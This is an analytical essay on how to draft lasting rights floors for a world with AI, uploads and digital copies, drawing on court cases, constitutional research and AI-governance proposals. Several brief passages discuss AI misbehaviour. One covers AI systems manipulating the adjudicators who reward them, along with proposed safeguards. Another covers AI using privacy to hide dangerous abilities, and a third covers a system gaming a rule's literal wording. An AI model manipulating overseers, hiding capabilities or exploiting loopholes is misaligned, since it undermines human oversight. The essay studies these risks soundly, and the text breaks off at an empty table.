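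If an upload owned the file that stores its mind the way people own cars, it could pledge the file as security for a loan, and the lender could repossess it. The law therefore needs to treat the file as it treats a living body, which a person controls but may not sell. The machine that runs the upload could remain ordinary property, as a rented flat does, provided the owner had to let the upload move its file elsewhere before switching the machine off.

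Even this rule is unclear when applied to backups. A backup that has never run seems to belong to the person it was copied from. Once someone runs it, it is a person, and the original's continued ownership of it would be slavery.

### From wiretaps to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of Americans' "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* recounts how the Supreme Court has spent nearly a century applying those words to new technology. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the court held that federal agents had not searched anything when they tapped a Seattle bootlegger's telephones without entering his property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the amendment protects a "right to be let alone" however the government intrudes. He also predicted that scientists might find ways of "exploring unexpressed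 beliefs, thoughts and emotions".

The Supreme Court adopted Brandeis's view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after the FBI attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth. It ruled that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and in later cases courts have asked whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents used a thermal imager to detect the heat of marijuana lamps through the walls of a house. The court ruled that this was a search and said it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the amendment was adopted. But it limited the ruling to devices that are not in general public use, so the protection could erode once thermal imagers were cheap and widely sold.

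*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which masts a phone connects to. Earlier cases had held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a business. The Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to these records, because people can hardly live without phones and the records reveal nearly everywhere they go. In June 2026, *Chatrie* extended the protection to two hours of Google's location data, which police had used to find a man who robbed a credit union.

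The law professor Orin Kerr proposed an explanation for this pattern in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). He argued that courts tighten the rules when technology makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, and loosen them when it helps criminals, to restore the earlier balance. After cars made it easy to move illegal alcohol, for instance, the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant.

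The thesis fits the cases well, but it doesn't establish how much adjustment is enough. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) sided with the government in *Chatrie* and argued that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he calls the decision surprising and says people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

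Courts also adjust slowly. *Katz* came 39 years after *Olmstead*. The police searched Chatrie's data in 2019. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Google had moved such data onto users' own devices and could no longer answer that kind of request. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant. If mind-reading arrived suddenly, many people could lose their privacy before a court restored it.

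It is also unclear what balance courts would restore. In the past, the police could not read a suspect's thoughts, so restoring the old balance would mean a complete ban. The Fourth Amendment has never provided such a ban, since officers with a valid warrant may read a diary. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing suspects to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court held in 1966 that it does not stop the police from taking a suspect's blood, because blood is physical evidence rather than testimony. An upload's memories would be both.

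### Laws for brain data

Some lawyers and ethicists want separate rights for the mind. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four such rights. Cognitive liberty would let people use or refuse technology that affects their brains. Mental privacy would protect brain data, mental integrity would forbid harmful interference, and psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of identity from unwanted change.

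Chile went furthest in law, with a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires legislation to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset that records the brain's electrical signals. Its American maker, Emotiv, kept his data in its cloud, and he could not export it without a paid licence. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to review the device. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which sets non-binding standards for many more countries.

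Critics such as the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz reply that existing rights to privacy, bodily and mental integrity, and freedom of thought already cover these dangers, and that adding new rights may weaken them. The Emotiv case gives the critics some support, because deleting a customer's data on request is an ordinary remedy under European data-protection law, which has no special right for brains. But a specific law would at least set out what a company may do with a brain recording, which is hard to tell in advance now because courts have seldom had to say what freedom of thought forbids.

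Specific laws may also go out of date sooner. Chile's wording protects a person wearing a fairly crude headset, but a court could doubt whether it protects an upload, which has no brain. The upload would need protection more, because its whole state would already be on a disk and nobody would have to scan it. By contrast, a decoder that Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas described in 2023 could reconstruct the gist of a story someone was hearing, but only after about 16 hours of brain scans from that person, who could defeat it by thinking about something else. Making sense of an upload's state might still be difficult, but Filan and Assadi agree that researchers can already study the inside of an AI system better than a human brain.

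### Guessing thoughts from public behaviour

Much of what people want to keep private can be inferred from their behavior. Michal Kosinski and colleagues found in 2013 that a simple model could often infer personal traits from what people had liked on Facebook. Given the likes of one gay man and one straight man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time. A law about brain data does not cover such inferences. California's 2024 law on neural data expressly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it covers a headset that detects depression but not software that detects it from typing.

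The privacy principle in *Human Dignity* does cover such software, because it requires consent for any detailed inference about mental states by technological means. That may be too broad. An autistic man whose glasses detected that a colleague was annoyed would need the colleague's permission, although anyone else in the room could see the annoyance unaided. Cotton-Barratt worries that the rule would restrict people's use of technology to help their own thinking, and wonders whether it is really about gathering data. But restricting only data gathering would give little protection against inferences from what people had done in public.

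A more workable rule would restrict what others may do with an inference. For example, an employer could not reject an applicant because software had guessed that she was depressed, whatever data the software had analysed. This would protect her chance of getting the job without keeping her depression private. If almost everyone could make sufficiently accurate inferences, it might be impossible to guarantee privacy, and the law would mostly be left with limiting how people use what they learn.

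### A copy who knows the same secrets

A new copy knows everything its original knew, including passwords, an affair or a private opinion of a sister. It learned none of this by spying, and the memories belong to it as much as to the original. If the copy published a memoir, it would expose the original's private life, but letting the original forbid the memoir would stop the copy from talking about its own childhood.

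Copies would know each other's secrets from before they separated. Former spouses have a milder version of this problem, which the law partly solves by protecting some confidences between them. Copies could similarly owe each other a duty not to reveal what they learned before separating, at least where revealing it would seriously harm the other. The duty should probably weaken over time, since a copy that has lived apart for fifty years has a stronger claim to tell its own story. Other people's secrets are simpler, because a copy, such as an accountant's, should be bound by the same confidentiality as the original.

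Even under a good privacy rule, copying would make secrets harder to keep. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, one person will probably keep it for decades, but 100 copies have a 63% chance of letting it out within the year. Police could also run a stolen backup and question it while the original stayed silent. A right against self-incrimination would have to cover what one copy can say about another, or it would not protect anyone who had made a backup.

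### Looking for dangerous plans

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city, such as a way to make nuclear weapons in a kitchen. Ordinary policing would fail, because a few people in any large population would want to do it. He argued that preventing such attacks might require constant surveillance of everyone, and described a world where each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. If he is right, it could become impossible to maintain both a strict privacy floor and a floor of physical safety.

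The argument is sound if the weapon needs nothing but knowledge. Most weapons also need materials or equipment, and watching the sale of those is less intrusive than watching everybody. Reading minds would be a poor substitute even if it were accurate. In a city of a million people where ten are planning a massacre, a test that is right 99% of the time would flag about ten plotters and 10,000 innocent people. The police would still have to investigate all of them, and most of the investigations would intrude further.

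Some monitoring could increase freedom. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a government might release prisoners if it could watch them closely enough to prevent another crime. Many prisoners would accept that exchange. Such monitoring is much harder to justify for people who have committed no crime, but a government that had built the system for prisoners could cheaply extend it to everyone else.

The conflict is sharpest for digital minds. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems. They argue that a system could use privacy to hide new and dangerous abilities, and that wars are more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. An upload that could copy and improve itself would raise the same concerns, but it might also be a former human whom the privacy floor was written to protect.

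Inspections to find enslaved copies would also intrude on privacy, because an inspector would have to look at what a private computer was running, which might be another person's thoughts. A program could inspect the computer instead and tell officials, human or AI, only whether it had found an unregistered mind. This would limit the damage to privacy if people could check that the program reported nothing more, but whoever controlled its updates could change what it searched for.

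## Stating a floor by what it protects

Chile's constitutional amendment on brain activity might not protect an upload, which has no brain. The drafters could instead have stated the protection they wanted, roughly that nobody should learn a person's thoughts without permission. Such wording depends less on present technology, so it should go out of date less often. There are several ways to write it, and some leave more for later people to decide than others.

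### Concepts and conceptions

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought about. And if a child convinced him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along.

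Dworkin called this an appeal to the concept of fairness, as opposed to a conception, which is a particular theory of what fairness requires. A parent who tells three children to share sweets fairly, instead of laying down a conception such as four sweets each, leaves them to work out whether the child who missed lunch should get more. The children still can't do whatever they like, because they may get the answer wrong.

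Dworkin read the broad clauses of the US Constitution as appeals to concepts. Capital punishment was standard when the Eighth Amendment banned cruel and unusual punishments. That would be enough to show that the clause allows execution if the drafters had laid down their own conception of cruelty, but if they appealed to the concept, judges have to decide for themselves whether execution is cruel. The same reasoning can extend a clause to new people. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* gives the example of the equal protection clause, whose drafters did not mean to ban sex discrimination. On Dworkin's view, that leaves open whether sex discrimination denies women equal protection.

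Dworkin's approach lets later people apply a guarantee to new facts, which is what uploads and copies require. It also lets them overrule the drafters' moral judgement, which people who want to entrench a floor may not welcome. A drafter in 2026 might welcome a ruling that tormenting an upload is cruel, but be horrified by a later ruling that deleting one is not. It is hard to allow the first ruling without risking the second, because both depend on judges deciding for themselves what counts as cruel.

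### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal to write one

Capabilities offer a more definite starting point. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten that she considered central:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relations with animals and nature
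- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum argued that governments owe every citizen at least a threshold level of each capability, and that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. She left the details to each country.

Several items on Nussbaum's list of capabilities would suit an upload as well as anyone now, since an upload could make friends, play and plan its life. Others depend on a particular conception of human life. Nussbaum describes the first capability as living "to the end of a human life of normal length", which would be hard to interpret if most people lived to 300 and a few still died at 85. The last item includes a right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, which would be of little use if employers had stopped hiring humans.

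Amartya Sen, who originated the capability approach, accepted lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, but he objected to theorists fixing one permanent list without public discussion. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he observed that newly independent India could reasonably focus on elementary education and basic health in 1947, without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made communication an important capability for all Indians.

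Sen's refusal to fix a list avoids the risk that the list becomes obsolete, but it leaves people with no written entitlements to sue under. Nussbaum replied that a theory of justice has to specify some content. She seems right, at least about floors, because people facing the transition want to know what they will be able to demand.

### Naming the threat but not the remedy

A building code can require two staircases, or it can require that everyone inside be able to get out before smoke overcomes them. The second rule specifies an interest (getting out alive) and a threat (fire), and the builder can choose the remedy, which could be staircases, sprinklers or something not yet invented. This form suits the view that rights protect people against standard threats. Reeves's account of fair trials has the same structure, since juries are only one way to reduce the risk of a mistaken conviction.

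Naming the threat limits what a guarantee can require. A right to safety from fire requires much less than a general right to safety, which could require almost anything. But the named threat can go out of date. The Third Amendment protects the home against soldiers, so it doesn't help people whose landlord installs cameras. A drafter who names the threat has to guess which dangers will persist. Leaving it out means trusting later officials not to expand the guarantee until nobody can afford it.

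### Predicting what a court would decide

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) argue in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that every AI system should respect abstract negative rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They leave out positive rights because they see the state as the natural provider of benefits and see no reason for every AI system to supply health care or pensions. Their proposal could therefore cover bodily integrity but not a minimum income.

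Under this proposal, an international convention would list the rights without trying to define them precisely. An action would comply with them if and only if a particular system of courts or commissions would judge that it did. Most cases would never reach those bodies. Instead, the AI system would learn from past judgments, statutes and human feedback to predict what they would decide, and would drop any plan with too high a risk of a violation.

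An AI system also needs a reason not to risk violating rights for the sake of its main task. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest capping the task's reward at a maximum, R, and subtracting a penalty of R/p for violating a right, where p is the probability with which the system should respect that right. That must be a slip, because if p is 99%, the penalty is only 1.01 times R, and a plan with a 98% chance of violating someone's rights could still be worth carrying out. The formula works if p is the highest acceptable chance of a violation. If that limit is 1%, the penalty is 100 times R, so any riskier plan has an expected penalty larger than the greatest possible reward.

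Bajgar and Horenovsky think general values will hold up better than specific rules in unforeseen situations, partly because a capable system barred from its preferred plan may look for the closest alternative that the rules don't literally forbid. A robot told to stay a metre away from people, for example, might knock someone over with a two-metre pole. A system that tries to predict how a court would judge that act should be less likely to do it.

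Dworkin thinks judges can misapply the concept of cruelty, whereas Bajgar and Horenovsky count an action as compliant if the adjudicators would approve it. Under their definition, the only errors are ones the adjudicators would themselves correct later. This makes the right much easier to teach to a machine, but the machine's respect for rights can be no better than the adjudicators'. There may also be no useful record to learn from, since no court has yet ruled on whether stopping a copied upload is killing. A system trained on past judgments would have to guess.

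### Two floors redrafted

It is easier to judge abstract wording by trying it. Here are two floors in a familiar form and in a form that names what they protect:

- **Income, old version.** The state shall pay every person $15,000 a year.
- **Income, new version.** Every person must be able to stay alive and healthy and take part in the ordinary life of their society, whatever happens to the demand for their work or the price of what they need.
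- **Body, old version.** Nobody may alter a person's body or intervene in it without free and informed consent, where it is reasonable to seek consent.
- **Body, new version.** Nobody may alter, damage, stop or take over anything that a person needs in order to think, feel and stay alive, without free and informed consent, where it is reasonable to seek consent.

The old rule on the body follows the principle in *Human Dignity*. The table shows how each version fares with the six failure modes.

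| Failure mode | Income, old | Income, new | Body, old | Body, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | If goods are free | If goods are free | For uploads | No |
| Eroded | Yes | Only if officials stop updating it | As more of a person moves outside the body | No |
| Obstructive | If something other than cash would help more | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, for landlords and power companies |
| Indeterminate | "Person" | "Person", "ordinary life" | "Person", "body" | "Person", "stay alive" |
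| Jointly unsatisfiable | If copying is unlimited | If copying is unlimited | Hardly | If copying is unlimited |
| Exploitable | By copying | By copying or creating expensive needs | Hardly | By leaving copies on other people's machines |

Abstraction helps most with erosion. In the example of soaring rents, $15,000 would pay for only 12 days of rent, energy and food, while the new income rule would still require enough for the year. Similarly, suppose a woman with dementia has an implant that keeps half her memories on a company's server. The new rule on the body covers both the implant and the server, while the old rule covers only the implant and would protect less of her as more of her memory moved to the server.

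The floor could still erode through the way the new income rule is administered. Someone has to turn "ordinary life" into a payment, and that figure may then rise only with prices, as the American poverty line has. Abstract wording helps because officials can correct the figure without amending a constitution, and a court can order them to, though neither is certain to happen.

The results for indeterminacy are mixed. The new rule on the body removes the question of whether an upload has a body. The new income rule suits fast minds better than a fixed yearly sum, but it does not settle whether the state must pay to run them at full speed or may slow them down to save electricity. "Ordinary life" is a little vague from the start, whereas "body" is clear for almost everyone until uploads exist and then fails completely for them. For most purposes mild vagueness is better, because courts get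 practice with it before the hard cases arrive. All four versions still contain the word "person", so it can remain unclear who is covered.

The new rule on the body is also too broad. An upload needs electricity to think, so a power company that cuts off an upload for not paying has stopped something the customer needs to stay alive. Drafters could limit the rule to what a person "directly" needs, but lawyers would then argue about whether that includes electricity. A rule that describes the protected interest more generally tends to cover more people who can affect it, and not all of them should need permission.

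### A hungry copy is not a sham

Stating a floor more abstractly is unlikely to do much about claims that people manufacture or floors that cannot all be met together, because those failures come from the number of claimants. The two redrafts mostly support this. If a digital mind needs $83 a year, meeting its needs costs about 1/180 as much as paying it $15,000. If the number of minds doubles every month, that growth cancels the saving in about seven and a half months.

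The new versions are worse in some ways. A flat payment gives nobody a reason to create a mind with expensive needs. Under the new income rule, someone could design a mind that is wretched without a hundred times the usual computing power, and the state would have to supply that power. Under the new rule on the body, someone could put 10,000 copies on a rented server and stop paying the rent. The server's owner could not switch the copies off without their consent, and keeping them running would cost $830,000 a year, at $83 each. The old rule would not have caused this problem, because the copies have no bodies.

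But abstraction does help with some conflicts between floors. A school may have one rule that outside doors must stay locked to keep intruders out, and another that they must open freely in case of fire. It can't follow both, but if the rules named the two dangers instead, it could fit doors that open only from the inside. Similarly, a program that reports only unregistered minds might reduce the conflict between privacy and the search for enslaved copies. Abstract wording can remove a conflict between two remedies, but not one between two groups of people who need the same electricity.

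Stating a right by what it protects can also defeat some manufactured claims. If the vote in English counties had belonged to everyone with a real stake in the county, rather than everyone with land worth forty shillings, a court could have rejected a landowner's dependants who held their plots only on paper. This would have been hard to prove, as it was under the laws against sham conveyances, but the wording would have supported the court. Copies are different because their claims are genuine. A copy made purely to collect an income needs electricity as much as any other copy, and its claim looks stronger the more faithfully a judge applies the purpose of the floor.

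The remedy therefore has to be another rule that limits what creators may do, since rewording the guarantee cannot do that. It could be a quota on new persons or a bond from whoever creates them. Drafters could state this rule abstractly too, for instance by forbidding anyone to create a person without securing what that person will need.

### Who decides what the words mean

Abstract words give power to whoever interprets them. The New Republic's *A Womb with a View* criticizes Dworkin for reading the clauses of the Bill of Rights so abstractly that they merge into "a general mandate" for judges. The New Republic's *Earl Warren Is Dead* notes that Dworkin encourages elected officials to reason about moral principles too, but that judges get the last word. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin answered that the law itself requires judges to make value judgments, and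 to do so in a structured and disciplined way. That safeguard depends on judges being conscientious, so it offers little protection against a government that has appointed its friends to the court.

Automation could make a captured court more dangerous. If the court rules that some kind of deletion is not killing, human officials may hesitate or resign, but a million AI systems trained to predict its rulings would all change their behaviour at once. Bajgar and Horenovsky offer a partial solution, in which an AI system avoids anything that any court in an international network might condemn. A government would then have to capture every court in the network to loosen the restriction. But this works only for negative rights, which an AI system can respect by doing nothing, and not for a right to an income, which a state must act to provide.

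The AI systems might also try to influence the court. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to manipulate the people who give it. They suggest giving the adjudicators AI assistants and letting later adjudicators reopen old judgments when better tools expose a deception. They also suggest having the system write down a plan and a forecast of its consequences, then deciding at random whether the system carries it out. If it doesn't, a later and more capable body judges the written description, and the system can't have influenced that body by acting on the plan. They still consider the problem open.

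An AI interpreter that nobody could influence would have a different defect. If one of the permanent AI enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman suggest applied the word "cruel" in 2126 exactly as it had in 2026, it would have replaced the general concept of cruelty with one fixed conception of it, which nobody had voted for. Abstract wording can adapt only if its interpreters can change their minds, which also makes it possible to mislead them.

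Precise wording would limit an interpreter's discretion and also help people enforce the floor. *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* (Ginsburg, 2010) argues that a written rule helps people agree on when the government has broken it. Someone who protests alone will probably fail, so people need to expect that others will join them. If the state pays $14,000 instead of $15,000, everyone can see the breach. If it decides that ordinary life does not require an AI agent, people may disagree about whether it has broken the rule, and may not protest.

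Ginsburg argues that people who expect outside conditions to change, for example through new technology, have a reason to write loosely and adjust later. People who expect to lose power, and don't trust whoever will hold it next, have a reason to spell everything out. He thinks distrust will usually influence drafters more. The transition would involve plenty of both changing conditions and distrust, and the people who most need floors are those who expect to lose power.

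Detailed rules give less protection than their supporters might hope. Brazil's cap on interest rates specified an exact number, but the government suspended it in one day. People can also tailor their evasion to a precise rule, as when a company splits itself into pieces that each fall just below a sales threshold.

A compromise is to state the interest and add a few fixed minimums. The income rule could guarantee a share in ordinary life and "in no case less than $15,000". That minimum would erode, but a scheduled review could raise it, and people would have a definite amount to defend if officials interpreted the rest of the rule too meanly. The rule protecting the body could include examples of violations that hardly anyone disputes, such as deleting the only copy of a person who wants to live. Such examples are consistent with Dworkin's distinction between a concept and a conception,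 since he observed that people who share a concept agree on many standard cases and test the controversial ones against them. The rule would lay down a conception only if it listed answers to the controversial cases.

### Do detailed constitutions last longer?

Some statistical evidence favours detail. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of every independent state since 1789, 792 in all, of which 192 were still in force. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years.

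They used a survival model, which estimates how each factor changes the risk that a constitution still in force will end in a given year. The factors included wars, coups, ethnic divisions and several features of the text. They measured detail by word count, rescaled to run from zero to one. Longer constitutions lasted longer, contrary to the researchers' expectation that they would be less adaptable and end sooner. The hazard ratio was 0.26, meaning that a constitution at the top of the scale had about a quarter of the yearly risk of one at the bottom.

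That ratio makes the effect of length look larger than it is, because it compares extremes. The constitutions Elkins and colleagues describe range from 165 words to about 115,000. If the scale covers that whole range, an extra 10,000 words, more than the US Constitution had in 1789, lowers the yearly risk by only about 11%. They themselves call longer constitutions "slightly more durable". Ease of amendment mattered far more. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one fairly hard to amend.

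Length is also a crude measure of detail, since a constitution can also be long because it covers many topics. Ginsburg acknowledges that word count does not distinguish detail from breadth. Thailand's 1997 constitution was both detailed and broad, and it lasted nine years.

More importantly, the study measures how long whole constitutions last, and a constitution can last longer than some of its provisions. Brazil's 1988 constitution is one of the world's longest constitutional texts, and Elkins and colleagues point out that it has lasted much longer than is typical for Latin America. It therefore counts as evidence that detail helps constitutions last. But it no longer contains its cap on interest rates, which was one of its most precise provisions.

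Detailed constitutions may even last longer because they need amending more often, a link Ginsburg draws in Quartz's *How should the US update its constitution*. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, a chapter comparing 100 democracies, finds that countries amend longer constitutions more often than the difficulty of their amendment rules would predict, though length explains only about 8% of the variation. The chapter treats this as a flaw, since the founders evidently wanted more stability than they got. Versteeg and Zackin are more favourable and describe specific, flexible constitutions as an alternative to entrenching broad principles.

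Whoever is right about that, the evidence gives little support to a floor that is both detailed and hard to change. It suggests that drafters who want to write $15,000 into a constitution should make the figure easy to amend. But they would then lose much of the protection against future majorities that made them want a constitutional floor.

### Minds whose wants somebody designed

All these ways of stating a floor assume that a claimant has interests before anyone decides how to protect them. Davis (2022), in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, denies that this will be true of many AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman hold that familiar rights will need "adaptation" to digital minds, which Davis considers a serious understatement. People formed their ideas of consent and exploitation in a world of humans and other animals. Evolution gave these creatures drives to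 survive and reproduce, so they resent serving a selfish master. But engineers can choose what an AI system wants, including what it will consent to and what will count as abusing it.

Davis imagines a Senate campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the bots keep filling everyone's feeds with increasingly strained arguments for their cause. Humans can bear silence much better than suffocation, because ancestors who did not mind suffocating died. A bot trained through a billion rounds on political advertisements might experience a ban from posting as humans experience a lack of air. Davis therefore thinks that, even if the bots matter morally, it is wrong to ask whether their freedom of speech outweighs other users' wish to be rid of them. On this account, the bots' trouble is that their makers gave them wants that conflict with everyone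 else's, rather than that somebody exploited them or ignored their consent, since they are doing exactly what they want.

The example is a good argument against simply extending free speech to AI systems. It is a weaker argument against a floor based on a deeper interest. "Nobody may cause a person severe suffering without a very good reason" applies to the bot as well as to a human, and it explains why banning the bot might be worse than banning a human. It might also suggest a remedy, such as giving the bots their own network where they could argue with each other. Davis says that designing a mind's motives increases our obligations to it, which suggests that some moral concepts still apply after the change.

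The objection is stronger against floors that depend on consent or need. The redrafted rule on the body lets a person agree to almost anything, so a company could build minds that happily agree to be deleted every evening. The redrafted income rule promises each person what they need, so the company could also build minds that need almost nothing and want to work all day. The company would break neither rule, however the minds came to want such lives. Bostrom and Shulman accept that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard, but simply banning it is difficult because every want of a designed mind came from somebody's design.

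Uploads are a much easier case. A person who uploads keeps their evolved wants, including a wish to go on living and a dislike of servitude, so consent would mean roughly what it means now, at least until someone edited the upload. The abstract floors above therefore suit humans and former humans better than minds that engineers make from scratch.

In the comments on Davis's post, Bostrom replied that the propositions were "the wreckage of an abandoned book project", which he and Shulman had published as an outline because other priorities came up. They had tried to say true things about a wide range of scenarios, partly because nobody knows which will happen. He agreed that analogies with familiar cases probably work poorly here, but thought reasoning from first principles might be at least as prone to error, and hoped using both would avoid the worst mistakes.

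That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not address the point about designed wants. Bostrom and Shulman come closer to addressing it with their proposition that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. Had the campaign followed that advice, it would not have built bots that could never bear to stop posting. But the advice is for the people who make a mind, whereas both redrafted floors apply only once the mind exists.

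## Settling floors now while leaving room to revise them

If no wording can keep a floor up to date, drafters could wait to write one until the transition is over. By then they would know whether anyone can upload a mind and what a home costs, which in 2026 they can only guess. Or they could settle the floor now and include rules for changing it.

### The case for waiting

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a general reason for not settling too much in advance. A "viatopia" is an intermediate stage that leaves society well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to education, which helps teenagers even if they have no idea what they want to do with their lives.

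He contrasts this approach with designing an ideal society and aiming for it. Most past utopias look dystopian now, and he expects ours would look just as bad to our descendants. He also rejects simply solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because the transition will bring many huge problems at once and somebody will have to choose between them.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a small group may have to use very powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, but that the group should then hand the future over to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He opposes locking in the values of any group, even a whole modern society, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago. A Roman list of guaranteed rights would presumably have included the right to own slaves.

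Both arguments are mainly about final decisions, and a floor leaves most decisions open. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes both keeping many futures possible and having institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. People who are starving, or whose employer edits their thoughts, can't contribute much to a debate about the future, so some floors may be part of a good intermediate state. A reader of Soares's essay pointed out that keeping the future free leaves torture possible. It is hard to imagine our descendants regretting a permanent ban on torture, even though it would impose a present opinion on them.

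The case for waiting is stronger when it comes to the details of a floor. MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and gives free choice of occupation as one example. That freedom would mean little if employers stopped hiring humans, so even a list designed to suit almost any plan of life can go out of date.

### The case for promising early

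In *Human Dignity*, Cotton-Barratt says that agreeing on principles might make them more likely to come true, and might also make people confident now that they will. If only the first benefit mattered, he thinks we could reasonably leave the problem to future people, who would probably recognise what was important. But he writes that the benefits of confidence come "reasonably early, or not at all", because they depend on how people behave during the transition.

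Suppose a dockworkers' union is deciding whether to fight the automation of its port. Automation will double the members' incomes if the government keeps its promise of a minimum income, and leave them with nothing if it doesn't. A member who cares only about average income should accept automation if the government is more than 50% likely to keep its promise, and a more cautious member would want better odds. Raising the members' estimate of that likelihood from 40% to 80% could end the dispute, even if the promise stayed the same.

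Cotton-Barratt thinks floors suit this purpose because they could be cheap to uphold and leave the bigger questions for later, so groups that disagree about those questions could still support the floors. He would begin with an open letter and proclamations by governments or AI companies, and leave laws and rules for AI systems until last. This order may delay much of the confidence he wants, because an open letter gives the dockworkers little reason to change their estimate. At least some of the guarantee would therefore have to be binding early.

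Another reason not to wait is that the people who most need a floor may later lack the power to demand one. Dockworkers can close a port today, but a strike would achieve nothing once machines did all the work. Workers negotiate pensions before they retire for much the same reason. Cotton-Barratt's hope that future people would do the right thing is less comforting if the people in charge no longer need anyone else's labour. An early agreement would at least give workers a promise to appeal to, though it would not preserve their power, and a later government could break it, as Congress broke the gold clauses.

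### Whether a promise that can change reassures anyone

Every chance to revise a floor is also a chance to weaken it. If each review carried a 5% risk that the government would make the floor ineffective, the floor would have a 74% chance of surviving 30 years with reviews every five years, but only a 21% chance with annual reviews.

Making a promise unchangeable may not make it more convincing. If the dockworkers can see that copying would make their income unaffordable, they will expect the government to stop paying it, whatever the constitution says. They might then find it easier to believe a promise that includes a sensible procedure for changing it.

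What the government may revise also matters. Members of a pension scheme rarely object if the trustees can change banks, but they would object strongly if the trustees could halve their pensions. A revisable floor can reassure people if the interest it protects is fixed and only the means of protecting it can change, provided they trust whoever chooses the means.

### A German right with no amount in it

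The German Federal Constitutional Court's *judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* applied this idea to a minimum income. From 2005, Germany paid a single adult in need in its western states €345 a month, plus housing and heating. A child under 14 got 60% of that, or €207. Lower courts doubted that these amounts were constitutional and referred the question. The court reasoned as follows:

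1. The constitution protects human dignity and makes Germany a social welfare state. Together, these principles give every person in need a right to the means of physical existence and of a minimum of social, cultural and political life. Parliament must honour this right.
2. People must have a legal claim to the benefit. The state may not leave them to rely on charity.
3. The constitution does not fix the amount, because a dignified life requires different things under different economic and technical conditions. Parliament must set the amount, and has more freedom over social participation than over physical survival.
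4. Parliament may choose its method of calculation, but it must use reliable figures, disclose its working and justify any departure from the method.
5. Parliament must keep the amount up to date and respond promptly to changes such as rising prices.
6. Judges can therefore check whether the amount is evidently too low and whether parliament calculated it properly, but they may not choose an amount themselves.

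The court did not find the €345 evidently too low, but it rejected the way officials had calculated it. It accepted their starting point, which was the spending of the poorest fifth of single-person households, excluding those that lived mainly on social assistance. But the officials had then made deductions for things like furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any, and had left out education without giving a reason. They had also updated the result using a pension index that was designed partly to restrain pension spending and did not measure what poor people needed.

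The children's rate was worse because nobody had investigated what children needed. The court observed that "children are not small adults" and mentioned their need for school books and calculators.

The court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to recalculate. It kept the old rules in force until then, because striking them down immediately would have left no legal basis for paying anybody. People with unusual and continuing needs could claim extra help at once. If parliament missed the deadline, its new law would have to apply retroactively from January 1, 2011, so parliament could not save money by stalling.

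The casenote *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* describes the ruling as possibly the first in which a constitutional court conceived of a constitutional right to statutory benefits. The consistency test that its title refers to catches careless calculations more easily than ungenerous ones, so a government could pass it by carefully calculating a low amount. In 2014 the court upheld the later benefits, which its press release called *currently still constitutional*.

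The right could probably survive abundance, since parliament may provide cash, goods or services and may change its method, but the method the court approved might not. If nearly everyone lived on the guaranteed income, excluding recipients would leave almost nobody to survey, and including them would be circular because their spending would depend on what the state already paid them. The surveys also take place only every five years, and if output grew by 30% a year, it would rise about 3.7-fold between surveys.

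### What happens if nobody agrees on a change

There are several designs between a permanent floor and no floor at all. They differ most in what happens when politicians fail to agree.

| Design | If nobody agrees on a change | How someone could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
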